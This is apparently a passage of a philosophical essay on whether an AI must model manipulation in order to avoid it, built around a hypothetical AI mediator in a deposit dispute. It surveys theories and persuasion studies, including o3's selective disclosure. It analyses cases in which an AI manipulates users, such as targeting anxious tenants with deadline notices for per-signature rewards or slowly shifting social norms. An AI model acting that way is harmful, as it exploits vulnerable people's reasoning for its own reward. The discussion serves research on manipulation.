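# Whether avoiding manipulation requires an AI to model manipulation

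## What manipulation is, and three ways of not manipulating

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people ordinarily distinguish from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable choice. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define the influence that falls between the two. Until recently they seldom studied manipulation for its own sake, and much of the present interest comes from worries about online platforms and other technology. AI systems add to those worries because a system that gives advice, teaches or settles disputes changes what people believe and do as part of its job. Its developers want it to do so without manipulating anyone.

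According to one argument, an AI can reliably avoid manipulating people only if it has some model of manipulation, so that it represents which influences would manipulate which people. It would then avoid manipulation by restraining its persuasive skill, rather than because it lacked that skill. Judging this argument requires knowing what manipulation is and what it would mean for an AI to avoid it.

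### A deposit and a deadline

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and the landlord has kept the deposit, citing a stained carpet and a broken blind. They communicate through a mediator, an AI that helps people in a dispute reach an agreement. The landlord offers to return part of the money and tells the mediator that the offer expires at midnight. The tenant, who doesn't know about the deadline, has just written to ask about the carpet. The mediator has to decide whether to mention the deadline in its next message.

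The sentence is true, but its effect depends on who reads it. Ines took photographs on the day she moved in and has looked up how long a claim would take. She treats the deadline as one more fact, spends an hour comparing the offer with her chances, and then answers. Tom needs the money for his next flat. He reads the word "tonight", stops thinking about the carpet and accepts within two minutes. The next morning he cannot say why the sum had seemed fair. Staying silent about the deadline would not solve the mediator's problem, because Ines would then lose an offer she might have wanted without knowing it was about to expire.

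### Three accounts of the same sentence

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Persuasion is broader and includes any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Persuasive competence is the skill of predicting and producing such changes, whether by fair or unfair means. This short definition of manipulation hides real disagreements, which Tom's case illustrates.

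Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it focuses on something barely relevant to the choice. Tom believes nothing false, but his fear is out of proportion and he is thinking about midnight instead of whether the landlord's deductions were fair, so his emotion and his attention both fall short. On this account, the mediator manipulated him if it wrote "tonight" to frighten him, but not if it wrote the word to keep him informed, even though he was equally frightened in both cases.

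Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the manipulator must believe the induced state is faulty or whether the state must actually be faulty. A mediator that deliberately caused panic, mistaking it for proper urgency, would be manipulating on the second view but not on the first. Anne Barnhill adds that the manipulated person typically falls short in ways that don't serve their own interests, which would matter if the offer was the best Tom could get.

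The approach also has trouble with nagging and emotional blackmail, which put pressure on people without tricking them. Noggle replied in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads to a faulty mental state, while pressure leads to an akratic choice, one that someone makes against their own better judgement. If Tom knew that he ought to take an hour over the offer and signed anyway, his mistake was akratic. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still disputed.

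*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as, at its core, hidden influence: the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. By that test the bare sentence to Tom seems innocent, because the deadline is on his screen and he could point to it if a friend asked why he had signed in such a hurry. It would be manipulation if the mediator had gone through his earlier messages, noticed that he was short of money and held the deadline back until he was most anxious, because Tom would not know about any of that. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weak points in the way a person makes decisions.

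Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is being done. Hidden influence is also not always manipulative, since a nurse who assists at an operation may influence a patient who never notices her, without manipulating anyone. Klenk grants that the hidden-influence view solves a real problem. If a person sees the influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what has gone wrong. If he goes along unwillingly, the case begins to look like coercion. Any account that allows open manipulation has to find another way to distinguish it from both acceptable influence and coercion.

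Klenk draws it by looking at why the influencer chose the method. On his account, manipulators choose a method of influence while disregarding whether it reveals reasons to the person they want to move. He first called this carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. In the deposit case, the mediator manipulated both Tom and Ines if it mentioned midnight because messages with deadlines bring in more signatures, even though the sentence happened to inform Ines. It manipulated neither of them if it mentioned midnight because a tenant would want to weigh a deadline.

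It seems too easy to clear the mediator of manipulation if it could see the state Tom was in. A sentence that stops someone from thinking does not reveal any reasons to him, and a mediator that wanted to reveal reasons would have to care whether he understood them. Klenk's account allows for this, but whether the mediator manipulated Tom then depends a good deal on how much it could tell about him.

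The choice of account affects what a developer would build. A note under the message explaining why the mediator had brought up the deadline would address the hiddenness but not Tom's fear, and might even make the fear worse. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk raises a similar difficulty for definitions that simply list features of manipulation: a step towards transparency can interfere with preventing harm, and the list provides no guidance on which should take priority.

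Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen argue that no set of features is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation, and Cohen adds that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and innocent influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a problem with the working definition above. If "bypassing" reason means leaving it out altogether, hardly any everyday tactic qualifies, but if it means any appeal to feeling, then a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet qualifies, and perhaps so does dressing up for an interview. The definition includes "or exploiting" because, as Massimo Renzo points out, manipulators often need their victims to keep reasoning, and they turn that reasoning to their own ends. Tom, for example, signed because he reasoned that the offer would be gone by morning and he needed the money.

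Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that he can assess, as when the mediator sets Ines's photographs beside the landlord's list of deductions. The standard definition of deception, which the legal scholar Sunstein reports in *Manipulation* (2025), is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without a false statement. Coercion changes a person's options but leaves his reasoning intact, as when a landlord threatens to have Tom beaten up unless he signs.

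Manipulation doesn't require saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) counts deception as a special case of manipulation and gives an example of influence through true statements: someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes. In one of Sunstein's test cases, which is closer to the deposit example, a real estate company presents its information so that prospective tenants look only at the monthly price, though electricity, water and repairs will cost them a great deal more. A filter that checked the mediator's messages only for truth would have let the sentence to Tom through.

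### Four axes for AI systems

Most of these accounts started from human manipulators. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues propose four axes along which notions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine the four into a definition, because each has its own difficulties.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Causal influence diagrams make this precise. They are graphs that show a system's decisions, the variables in its surroundings and the quantity that its training maximises. The system has an incentive to control a variable when a path runs from its decision to its reward through that variable. If the developers reward the mediator for every signed agreement, the path runs from its message to Tom's state of mind, then to his signature, and then to the reward, so training could teach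 the system to make him panic. Rewarding it for how satisfied tenants are a month later would change which states of mind raise the reward, but the path would still run through the tenant's state of mind.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet posts, and a system can fail to act on an incentive it has.

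Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They state that this does not attribute a mind to the system. One test they review, by Henry Ashton, has four conditions: the system had other actions available, it can observe the result, it foresaw that its action would bring about the result, and the result benefits it. Only foresight is in doubt for the mediator. It meets the other three conditions because it could have left out the deadline, it observes the signature and it earns a reward for it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because the model's representation of the world is implicit and not easy to inspect. Philosophers also disagree about whether a system without intent can manipulate at all.

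Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition of manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they class it as persuasion if he consents and coercion if he doesn't. That would make an open guilt trip a form of coercion, which is not what Klenk or most people would call it.

Judging whether an action harmed someone requires a comparison. On one definition cited in the paper, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. It is unclear whether Tom would have been better off if nobody had mentioned midnight. He might have claimed the whole deposit and won, or he might have got nothing, in which case panicking left him better off. Comparing him with his own earlier state does not help, since people also change their minds for good reasons.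 Noggle would call frightening him manipulation whether or not the claim would have succeeded, so an action can be manipulative without being harmful.

### Inability, luck and disposition

Suppose a year of the mediator's transcripts contains no manipulative messages. The system may have been unable to manipulate anyone, even if it had tried. It may have been lucky, in that no case came up where manipulation would have been useful. Or it may have a disposition against manipulating, which is a stable tendency to refrain although it could manipulate. The transcripts would look the same in each case, but the three explanations support very different predictions about the following year.

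A newborn's crying gets its parents out of bed several times a night, but the newborn isn't manipulating them, because it can't choose a cry for its effect on their judgement. This inability is not restraint, and we couldn't use it to predict how the child will behave at the age of four. Inability in AI systems may be just as temporary. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons why a system might not act on an incentive to influence people, and developers work to overcome all three.

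The chess program is harder to place. A conventional engine outputs only moves, so it doesn't manipulate anyone's judgement about anything except chess because it can't. (It may set traps, but trickery in games is not ordinarily wrong.) Now suppose that the program is a general language model whose owner uses it only for chess. It hasn't manipulated anyone either, but only for lack of opportunity, and it might do so quite well if given the occasion. Carroll and colleagues mention Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, as a setting where manipulation seems useful for winning. An owner who switches from chess to Diplomacy will learn something about the model that any number of chess games would not have shown. Conversely, a system with random weights could, with extremely low probability, produce the most manipulative behaviour imaginable by chance, and it would be a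 mistake to infer a tendency from that.

Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose a tactful doctor knows this and believes in the operation, but her patient is hesitating. Telling him only the survival rate would be truthful and would probably persuade him. She gives him both figures instead, and since one has to come first, she makes sure he also takes in the second. She chooses her words so that he can bear to listen, which takes some sense of what would frighten him. Neither inability nor luck explains why she doesn't manipulate patients, because she has the skill and the opportunity every working day. If she began to steer them once the hospital paid her per operation, or once no colleague was in the room, that would be evidence against her having a disposition not to manipulate.

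Anyone testing an AI system for these differences has to distinguish three quantities. Capability is what the system can do when it tries, or when someone instructs it to. Propensity is how often it attempts manipulation under given conditions. Efficacy is how far its attempts change what people believe or do. A chatbot that flatters and nags in every other message but convinces nobody has high propensity and low efficacy. The doctor has the capability but a propensity close to zero.

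Capability, propensity and efficacy each need a separate experiment. A tester can measure capability by telling the system to manipulate and seeing what it produces. To measure propensity, she has to give it a goal and an opportunity to manipulate, without telling it to, and count the attempts. Measuring efficacy requires comparing people who receive the messages with people who don't. The result depends partly on who they are, since the same sentence had a large effect on Tom's judgement and hardly any on Ines's.

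The rival definitions also matter for measuring propensity. Susser and colleagues, as Klenk reads them, reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts that succeed in staying hidden. On that definition, if the Trojans had seen through the wooden horse, the Greeks would only have tried to manipulate them. A measure of propensity should count such failed attempts, because a clumsy attempt is as much evidence of what the system tends to do as a successful one. A measured propensity of zero is good evidence of a disposition not to manipulate only if the system was capable of manipulation and the test gave it an occasion to manipulate. Otherwise, inability or luck would explain the result just as well.

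### The question for mediators

The question is whether an AI system that has to influence people can have a reliable disposition not to manipulate them without representing which influences would manipulate whom. The disposition would have to hold for people and situations the system's developers did not foresee.

A conventional chess engine doesn't need to model manipulation to avoid it, because it is unable to manipulate anyone. Other systems need influence to serve their purpose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which is useful only if it changes what students believe. A mediator needs influence too, because parties who could settle without anyone changing their view of the dispute would hardly need one. Nor can a system rely on luck in work that consists of offers, deadlines and people who are short of money, because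 occasions for manipulation will come up constantly.

The mediator must influence Tom in one way or another, but it can still be faulted for the way it chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, the small design choices that steer people's decisions, when they are defended on the ground that some influence is unavoidable. Its example is a passenger on a crowded subway train, who is bound to bump into people but is not thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Saying as little as possible can also be wrong. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess and places at the opposite extreme the vice of withholding counsel that could help. The mediator must choose how and when to tell Tom that the offer expires at midnight, or else let it lapse without his knowing. Telling him in a way that leaves him able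 to think about the carpet takes persuasive skill, which looks very much like the skill that could frighten him into signing.

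## The argument that reliable avoidance requires a model of manipulation

The mediator has to know something about Tom to tell him about the deadline without frightening him, but it is less clear how much it has to know. A system could model manipulation in a thin sense by going quiet whenever a tenant sounds upset. It could also model manipulation in a rich sense by working out how each sentence would affect each reader and which of those effects would be unfair. The claim that avoiding manipulation requires a model of it is easy to accept in the thin sense but contentious in the rich one, so the two senses need separate names and tests.

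### Four grades of modelling

Sensitivity is the weakest grade, and a system has it if its behaviour varies with features that go with manipulation. A tester can check for it by changing one feature and holding the rest of the conversation fixed. For example, she can add a line to Tom's message saying he hasn't slept, and see whether the mediator's reply about the deadline changes. Passing this test is little evidence that the system models manipulation, because a filter that deletes the word "tonight" from messages to anyone who mentions sleep would also pass, even though it doesn't predict how the word affects people.

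A listener model predicts how a given person's beliefs and choices would change after a given message. The system must know more than that anxious tenants often sign, because they might sign just as often without hearing of a deadline. The tester therefore asks the system for two forecasts about each of several hundred new tenants, one with the deadline in the message and one without. She tosses a coin to decide which message each tenant gets, then compares the forecasts with what the tenants do.

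A system has a concept of manipulation if it can sort those predicted changes into manipulative and non-manipulative ones. A test of this needs cases in which people make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose two tenants in deposit disputes read the same notice and sign within five minutes, one because she had already worked out the lowest sum she would accept and the other because she panicked. A system with the concept would classify the two cases differently, and would still do so if the dispute were about a divorce or a neighbour's hedge. The tester has to mark the system's answers against people's judgements, so she has no standard to mark against where people disagree.

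Production skill is the ability to devise manipulative influences. To test it, the tester instructs the system to manipulate people and measures the effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in participants' beliefs and their later behavior, and compares the model with a static flip card. It counts a belief as strengthened only for participants who start out neutral or on the model's side, and as flipped only for those who start out opposed. A large effect shows that the model can influence people, but the tester still has to examine how it did so to determine whether it manipulated them.

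*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that production skill, the top grade, depends on the other three. In its game, a persuader talks to a target about three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as how fast AI develops and how much the public trusts it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer another unwanted one if it knew everything. It will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular missing facts and not the other two. In some games the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in others it has to find out by asking.

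When the target was a program that reasoned strictly from its information and never volunteered anything, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of the games in which it could see the target's state. It won 6% of the games in which it had to ask, no better than the 10% the researchers took as chance. Human persuaders won 22% and 29% respectively. The researchers then had people play the target, with the same assigned preferences. Against them, o3 won 66% of the games when it could see what they knew and valued and 51% when it couldn't, even though it asked about their knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times on average when it couldn't see them. Given what they had heard, the people it persuaded practically never made a worse choice than the program would have. But the game was designed so that full information would have led them to a different proposal.

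So o3 could influence people by selective disclosure, but there isn't good evidence that it was planning around their states of mind. Moore and colleagues note that the 6% could reflect weak planning over several steps, or a style that doesn't suit targets who answer only what they are asked. People also drop hints, so o3 may have had less need to ask. The second experiment kept only 184 of its 413 games, mostly because many targets had misjudged their own best option at the start. o3 also dates from April 2025. Even so, the result raises the possibility that an AI mediator has enough skill to manipulate people but models its listeners too poorly to notice when it does so.

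### Premises and conclusion

The argument is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, who each defend only part of it. It has four premises.

- **P1.** Whether a message manipulates depends on the listener and the circumstances, and not on the wording alone.
- **P2.** Reliable avoidance means avoiding manipulation with unfamiliar people while still being useful to them.
- **P3.** A policy that does this must carry information about which messages manipulate whom.
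- **P4.** That information, joined to the persuasive competence a useful mediator needs, is enough to manipulate.

It follows that a system which reliably avoids manipulation could manipulate if it tried, so its restraint is a disposition.

P1 and P2 together imply sensitivity. If the same words manipulate Tom but inform Ines, and the mediator has to serve both, then its messages must vary with the reader.

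P3 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, "information" is meant statistically. Someone who saw which message the mediator chose for a tenant could guess, better than by chance, whether the deadline notice would have manipulated that tenant. This is still only sensitivity, extended to unfamiliar people. On the strong reading, the system contains predictions of how each message would change each listener and a way of sorting them, which amounts to a listener model and a concept of manipulation. The argument needs something close to the strong reading, because P4 relies on the predictions. Theorems about what competent agents must have learned are relevant to whether the weak reading leads to the strong one. A design that avoids manipulation in some other way would count against P3 on either reading.

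P4 is the claim that understanding manipulation well enough to avoid it also gives an AI the skill to manipulate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) comes close to asserting this when it warns that an AI that understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write the most persuasive content possible for that user. P4 has to meet the objection that recognizing something doesn't require the ability to produce it, as a museum curator may spot a forged Vermeer without being able to paint one.

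Stuart Armstrong comes nearest to the conclusion in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post whose idea he developed with Rebecca Gorman. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw satellite reports of five incoming missiles and decided not to pass the warning on. Armstrong imagines that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. A butler who serves the porridge without knowing this has not manipulated him. An AI butler that knows it still has to serve something or let Petrov go hungry, which would also affect him. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to protect Petrov by keeping the AI ignorant. He wants it to know how breakfast affects the decision but not to use that knowledge when it chooses the breakfast.

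### The deposit dispute in numbers

Some invented figures for the deposit dispute show how the premises work together. Suppose the mediator can send either evidence on how similar cases ended or the deadline notice. Of the tenants, 70% are calm, like Ines, and 30% are anxious, like Tom. The table gives the share who accept the offer at once and the share who would accept it after a day's reflection if the landlord were willing to wait.

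| Message (all figures invented) | Tenants | Accept at once | Accept after a day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on similar cases | Everyone | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Deadline notice | Calm (70%) | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Deadline notice | Anxious (30%) | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

The gap between the two percentages indicates manipulation by stipulation. Tarsney (2024) uses a similar criterion in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calling a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A day's reflection is a limited substitute for such conditions.

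Among a thousand tenants, 300 are anxious and 700 are calm. If the mediator always sends the notice, 675 sign at once, but only 564 would accept on reflection. Of the 111 surplus signatures, 90 come from anxious tenants. If it never sends the notice, 550 sign and there is no surplus, but the calm tenants lack a fact they could have used, and any of them still thinking at midnight lose the offer. If it sends the notice to calm tenants and the evidence to anxious ones, 585 sign at once and the surplus falls to 21. Sending the notice to anxious tenants too would add 90 signatures, but the number who would accept on reflection would stay at 564. To choose what to send each tenant, the mediator needs the contents of the table and a way to tell whether the tenant writing is anxious or calm.

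A mediator whose owner earned a fee per signature could use the same table. With no limit on notices, it would send one to everybody and wouldn't need to tell tenants apart. But if complaints limited it to 300 notices, it would send them to anxious tenants, where they would bring in 90 more signatures than the evidence would, compared with 15 more among calm tenants. To choose those tenants, it would look for the row with the largest gap, which is the same row the honest mediator looks for in order to avoid it.

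Choosing by listener also keeps the anxious tenants from learning about the deadline, a harm that these totals don't include. A better mediator would look for a third message. It might ask the landlord for another day before mentioning the midnight deadline to Tom, or tell him about the deadline together with his chances of winning a claim. To choose well, it would have to predict how anxious people react to a message that nobody has sent them before, which the table doesn't cover. Being useful to Tom therefore pushes the mediator towards a listener model that can handle new messages. A system that can invent a calming message for him is also closer to being able to invent an alarming one.

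The gap is still a crude sign, because the two percentages can be equal even when people changed their minds in opposite directions. If ten in every hundred people who read the evidence signed and regretted it, while ten others refused and regretted refusing, both figures would still be 55%.

### Whether wording is enough

One pair of cases is enough to establish P1, and Tom and Ines are such a pair. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) define manipulation in a way that depends on the listener. A system's message is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or attached a penalty to refusing. The system need not have intended anything. Kenton and colleagues concede that this definition is broad enough to include a joke that depends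 on a brief false belief, but they accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such cases. One of their examples is playing on someone's fears about a choice. They add that this may not be manipulation if the choice really is dangerous, so facts outside the conversation matter too.

A commenter on Armstrong's post about Petrov proposed a test that explicitly considers what the listener wanted at the start. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would have ended up with the blue pair whatever he had initially wanted, the AI was probably manipulating him. Another commenter objected that a shop would produce the same result by truthfully announcing that it has only blue shoes left. The landlord's deadline is similar to the shop's shortage, because he really did set it. Distinguishing a real shortage from a pushy assistant requires knowledge of the stock as well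 as the shopper.

Klenk's indifference criterion, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to generative AI, also challenges P1. Two mediators could send Tom the same notice with the same result, and only the one that chose it without regard to whether it revealed reasons to him would have manipulated him. Tom's reaction therefore can't settle whether he was manipulated, and the gap in the table is at best a symptom of manipulation. P1 survives because the circumstances include why a system chose a message, but P3 becomes harder to defend. A mediator that chose every message for the reasons it would reveal to Tom would need a listener model to predict what he would understand, but it might never have to work out what would manipulate him.

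P1 also doesn't specify how often the listener determines whether a message is manipulative. Threats and insults are objectionable with almost any reader, and a list of banned phrases would catch many of them. If only one tenant in ten thousand were like Tom, a mediator with such a list could go for years without manipulating anyone. In the invented table, three in ten are like Tom, and much of the argument's practical importance depends on the proportion being about that high.

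### What reliability asks for

A developer is free to decline the standard that P2 sets. She could limit the mediator to the kinds of tenant and dispute she has tested it on, and pass everyone else to a human. The mediator would then need no skill with unfamiliar people, although something would still have to recognize that a tenant was unfamiliar.

Usefulness is harder to give up. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews a 2024 proposal by Max Harms, who could not find a formal way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, Harms suggested penalising an AI for changing a person's values through either one. He admitted that this would discourage the AI from discussing even harmless subjects such as the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the penalty would restrict the AI even more than that, because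 plain facts can change what people want, though he later said he might have overstated this. A mediator working under such a penalty would often do best to send Tom nothing.

Byrnes also gives a reason to think that a useful AI must try to change what the listener believes. He doubts that an AI that supplies relevant information, but has no preference about what people conclude from it, could explain anything new and difficult, because a good explainer notices where the listener is confused and plans how to correct the confusion. This planning optimises the listener's beliefs, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it will change the listener's desires as well.

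This is hard to reconcile with the indifference that Armstrong wants. A butler that ignores how breakfast affects Petrov may still serve a decent breakfast, but a mediator that ignored how its words affect Tom could not explain the offer to him. The mediator's indifference would have to be narrower, so it could aim for Tom to understand the offer and be indifferent to whether he signs. This is different from the indifference to reasons that Klenk counts as manipulation. Aiming for understanding without also aiming for a signature is difficult when a better understanding of the offer makes a signature more likely, as it does for some calm tenants in the table.

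### Explanation and the listener's values

In another post, *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong came to doubt that one could specify "no manipulation" for an AI without also specifying what people value, though he had once thought it possible. An AI with the best intentions, trying to tell someone something important, would simplify, leave out arguably relevant details, stress what helps and play down what would only confuse. A clever manipulator does the same. Even an AI that presents every fact can manipulate someone through the order in which it presents them.

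The remaining test is whether the person understands the situation better at the end. Armstrong thinks this is hard to measure. Rewarding an AI for producing understanding also means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is close to what the designers wanted to forbid.

A commenter replied that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough, and that on this reasoning every good teacher would be a manipulator. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Greater understanding tends to bring a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. He mostly welcomes those changes but understands why people with other values object. So judging whether a lesson was explanation or manipulation requires using some values.

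If he is right, P3 requires more than it seemed to, because the mediator would need to know what Tom counts as a fair way of being led to sign, as well as predict whether he will. The table already depends on a judgement of this kind, since measuring against a day's reflection assumes that Tom's rested, unhurried opinion is the one that counts. A gap of 30 points would mean something quite different for a tenant who trusts his first impressions and knows that he talks himself out of good decisions overnight.

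Improving someone's understanding may not even rule out manipulating them, as a further comment under the post shows with a small calculation. A gambler always plays whichever of two slot machines he expects to pay more. He expects 1 per play from machine A and 2 from machine B. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so he overestimates both but is right to play B. Then someone shows him a long and honest record of B's payouts. His estimate for B falls to about 2/3 while his estimate for A stays at 1, so he switches to A and earns 1/6 less per play on average. The commenter would call this manipulation if someone did it on purpose, even though the gambler knows more than before.

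The mediator could do the same to Ines. It could give her accurate figures on how often tenants' claims fail but not correct her equally optimistic view of the landlord's offer. To foresee the problem, it would need to know what she believes about both options. This supports P1, since the same figures would help a tenant who was already realistic about the offer.

David Krueger replied to Armstrong that a specification of manipulation may still exist. He also finds it plausible that none exists, that the specification is too complex to grasp, or that "manipulation" names several conflicting notions. In his view, Armstrong shows only that naive attempts fail, and showing that every attempt must fail would be much harder. Another reply is based on a principle from computer security, where listing what is allowed is usually safer than listing what is forbidden. Designers could try to specify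 what explaining is and permit only that. Armstrong believes that explanation can be defined, but he isn't confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can.

Krueger is right that failed attempts to write a specification don't prove that writing one is impossible. But a specification would make the mediator's task easier only if it left out the listener's values. Otherwise, a mediator following it would have to model those values.

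### A confused picture of the self

Byrnes was looking for what John Wentworth calls a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful system searches it for loopholes or revises its whole picture of the world. He guesses that manipulation has no such definition, or none that would help in designing AI.

His reason lies in how people intuitively understand one another. They picture a person as having an inner self whose wants have no earlier cause. They call an action free if it traces back to the person's own self, and call the person manipulated if it traces back to someone else's. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. But no such uncaused self exists, because every want has causes in a person's biology and circumstances. The concept also depends on approval, since people tend to call influence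 "manipulation" rather than "counsel" when they dislike it.

Byrnes considers replacing the intuitive picture with a comparison, in which an AI manipulates someone if it pushes them away from the conclusions an idealised copy of them would reach with unlimited time to reflect. The table's column for a day's reflection is a more modest version of this. Byrnes wonders whether endless reflection would have a definite result or would drive the person mad. He also has no idea how to train such an abstract aim into the kind of AI he works on.

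If Byrnes is right, a good listener model undermines the concept of manipulation, because the better a system can predict people, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice came from the person or from what the system did to them. To a very good predictor, Tom would be one more thing that responds to pushes, like a pile of rocks someone is trying to balance. Byrnes sees a precedent in people who become skilled at changing what others want. They generally use the skill to the full and think of it as inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI might similarly keep its aversion to manipulating people but class everything it did to them as helpful advice. The argument from P1 to P4 concludes that reliable restraint needs a good model of people, but on this view such a model would gradually weaken the restraint.

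Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI with motives loosely like those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. Wentworth disagrees with him about that case and expects that a True Name exists. He supposes that a general intelligence solves problems by passing subproblems to parts of itself. If those parts manipulated each other or overwrote each other's goals, the intelligence couldn't do anything complicated. So it must have some way to prevent this, and perhaps different minds would arrive at the same one. Byrnes answers that human minds don't divide up so neatly, since someone drying a sweater for a party stays partly aware of the party throughout. Wentworth admits that his argument gives a reason to expect a definition but doesn't supply one.

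The free-will objection weakens the table less than it weakens the everyday word "manipulation." Both percentages measure what tenants do under two conditions, and someone who thinks every choice has prior causes can still measure that. The objection is stronger against using reflection as the standard. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is happy in hindsight to have been brainwashed, and he therefore wants people to judge an influence in advance. A manipulation thorough enough to last until the next day would produce no gap in the table.

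### If the concept is vague

Armstrong thinks there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, although he sees a difference between explanation and extreme manipulation. The concept of manipulation may be vague in the way "bald" is vague, with clear cases at both ends and no fact about where explanation stops and manipulation begins.

Most of the argument still holds despite this. A listener model predicts whether Tom will sign, and that prediction is right or wrong whatever the influence is called. P1 also holds, because a vague word can still apply to one person and clearly not to another. P2 has to be limited to avoiding clear cases. P4 is unaffected, because someone who wants Tom to panic has to predict how Tom will react but doesn't need a definition of manipulation.

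Without a natural line to discover, a system learning the concept of manipulation has to learn a line that somebody has drawn. If the developers forbid any message with a gap of more than ten points, the mediator can send the notice to Ines but not to Tom. If they forbid any gap of more than two points, it can send the notice to neither. The mediator's restraint would still be a disposition, but one to stay on one side of a line that people chose and could have put elsewhere.

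An arbitrary line works tolerably well as long as the system gains nothing by getting close to it. A mediator that earns a reward for each signature has a reason to find messages with a gap of nine points and to send the same tenant several of them. Byrnes fears a slower version of this, in which an AI that wants some outcome and also respects social norms gradually shifts the norms towards that outcome without ever breaking one. In the deposit dispute, tenants would come to think it normal to sign by midnight. The share who accept at once and the share who accept after a day would then rise together, so no message would cross the line.

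## What theorems about agents and world models add

According to P3, a policy that avoids manipulating unfamiliar people while staying useful to them must carry information about which messages manipulate whom. On the strong reading, the AI must contain a model of the listener and a concept of manipulation. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove similar claims, that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of that system. If one of their theorems applied to a mediator and a tenant, P3 would no longer depend on intuitions about Tom and Ines.

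### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant that may fly past at any angle and in any wind, and the regulator is in the hunter's brain. They measure success by entropy, the unpredictability of the outcome, and call a regulator optimal if it makes entropy as low as possible. By this measure, a mediator would regulate perfectly whether every tenant signed by midnight or every tenant walked away, because both outcomes are equally predictable.

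The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could make outcomes more predictable overall by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. So in any given state, an optimal regulator's responses all lead to the same outcome. It may still vary among those responses, but the variation achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator makes only one response in each state.

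Conant and Ashby count such a rule, which assigns a response to each state, as a model of the system. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though these are "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule can also be trivial, assigning the same response to every state. A mediator that answered all its tenants with "Thank you for your message" would count as a model of them, as long as no other policy made the outcome more predictable.

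In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the claim false if "making a model" has its usual meaning of reconstructing how a system works from information about it. He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly. A mediator that could do this would know whether Tom was panicking without having to infer it from his messages.

Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. In his version, information arrives in two rounds. Suppose the mediator reads Tom's file on Monday and may keep only a note about it. On Tuesday it learns which problem it faces, such as an expiring offer, an apology from the landlord or a demand for photographs. It must make the best possible decision from the note and Tuesday's information alone. Wentworth assumes that the note is as short as possible without making any decision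 worse. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that whenever two files support different conclusions about the tenant, at least one problem calls for different decisions. Under these conditions, the note must differ between two files exactly when they support different conclusions, so it is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for what Tom is like, given his file.

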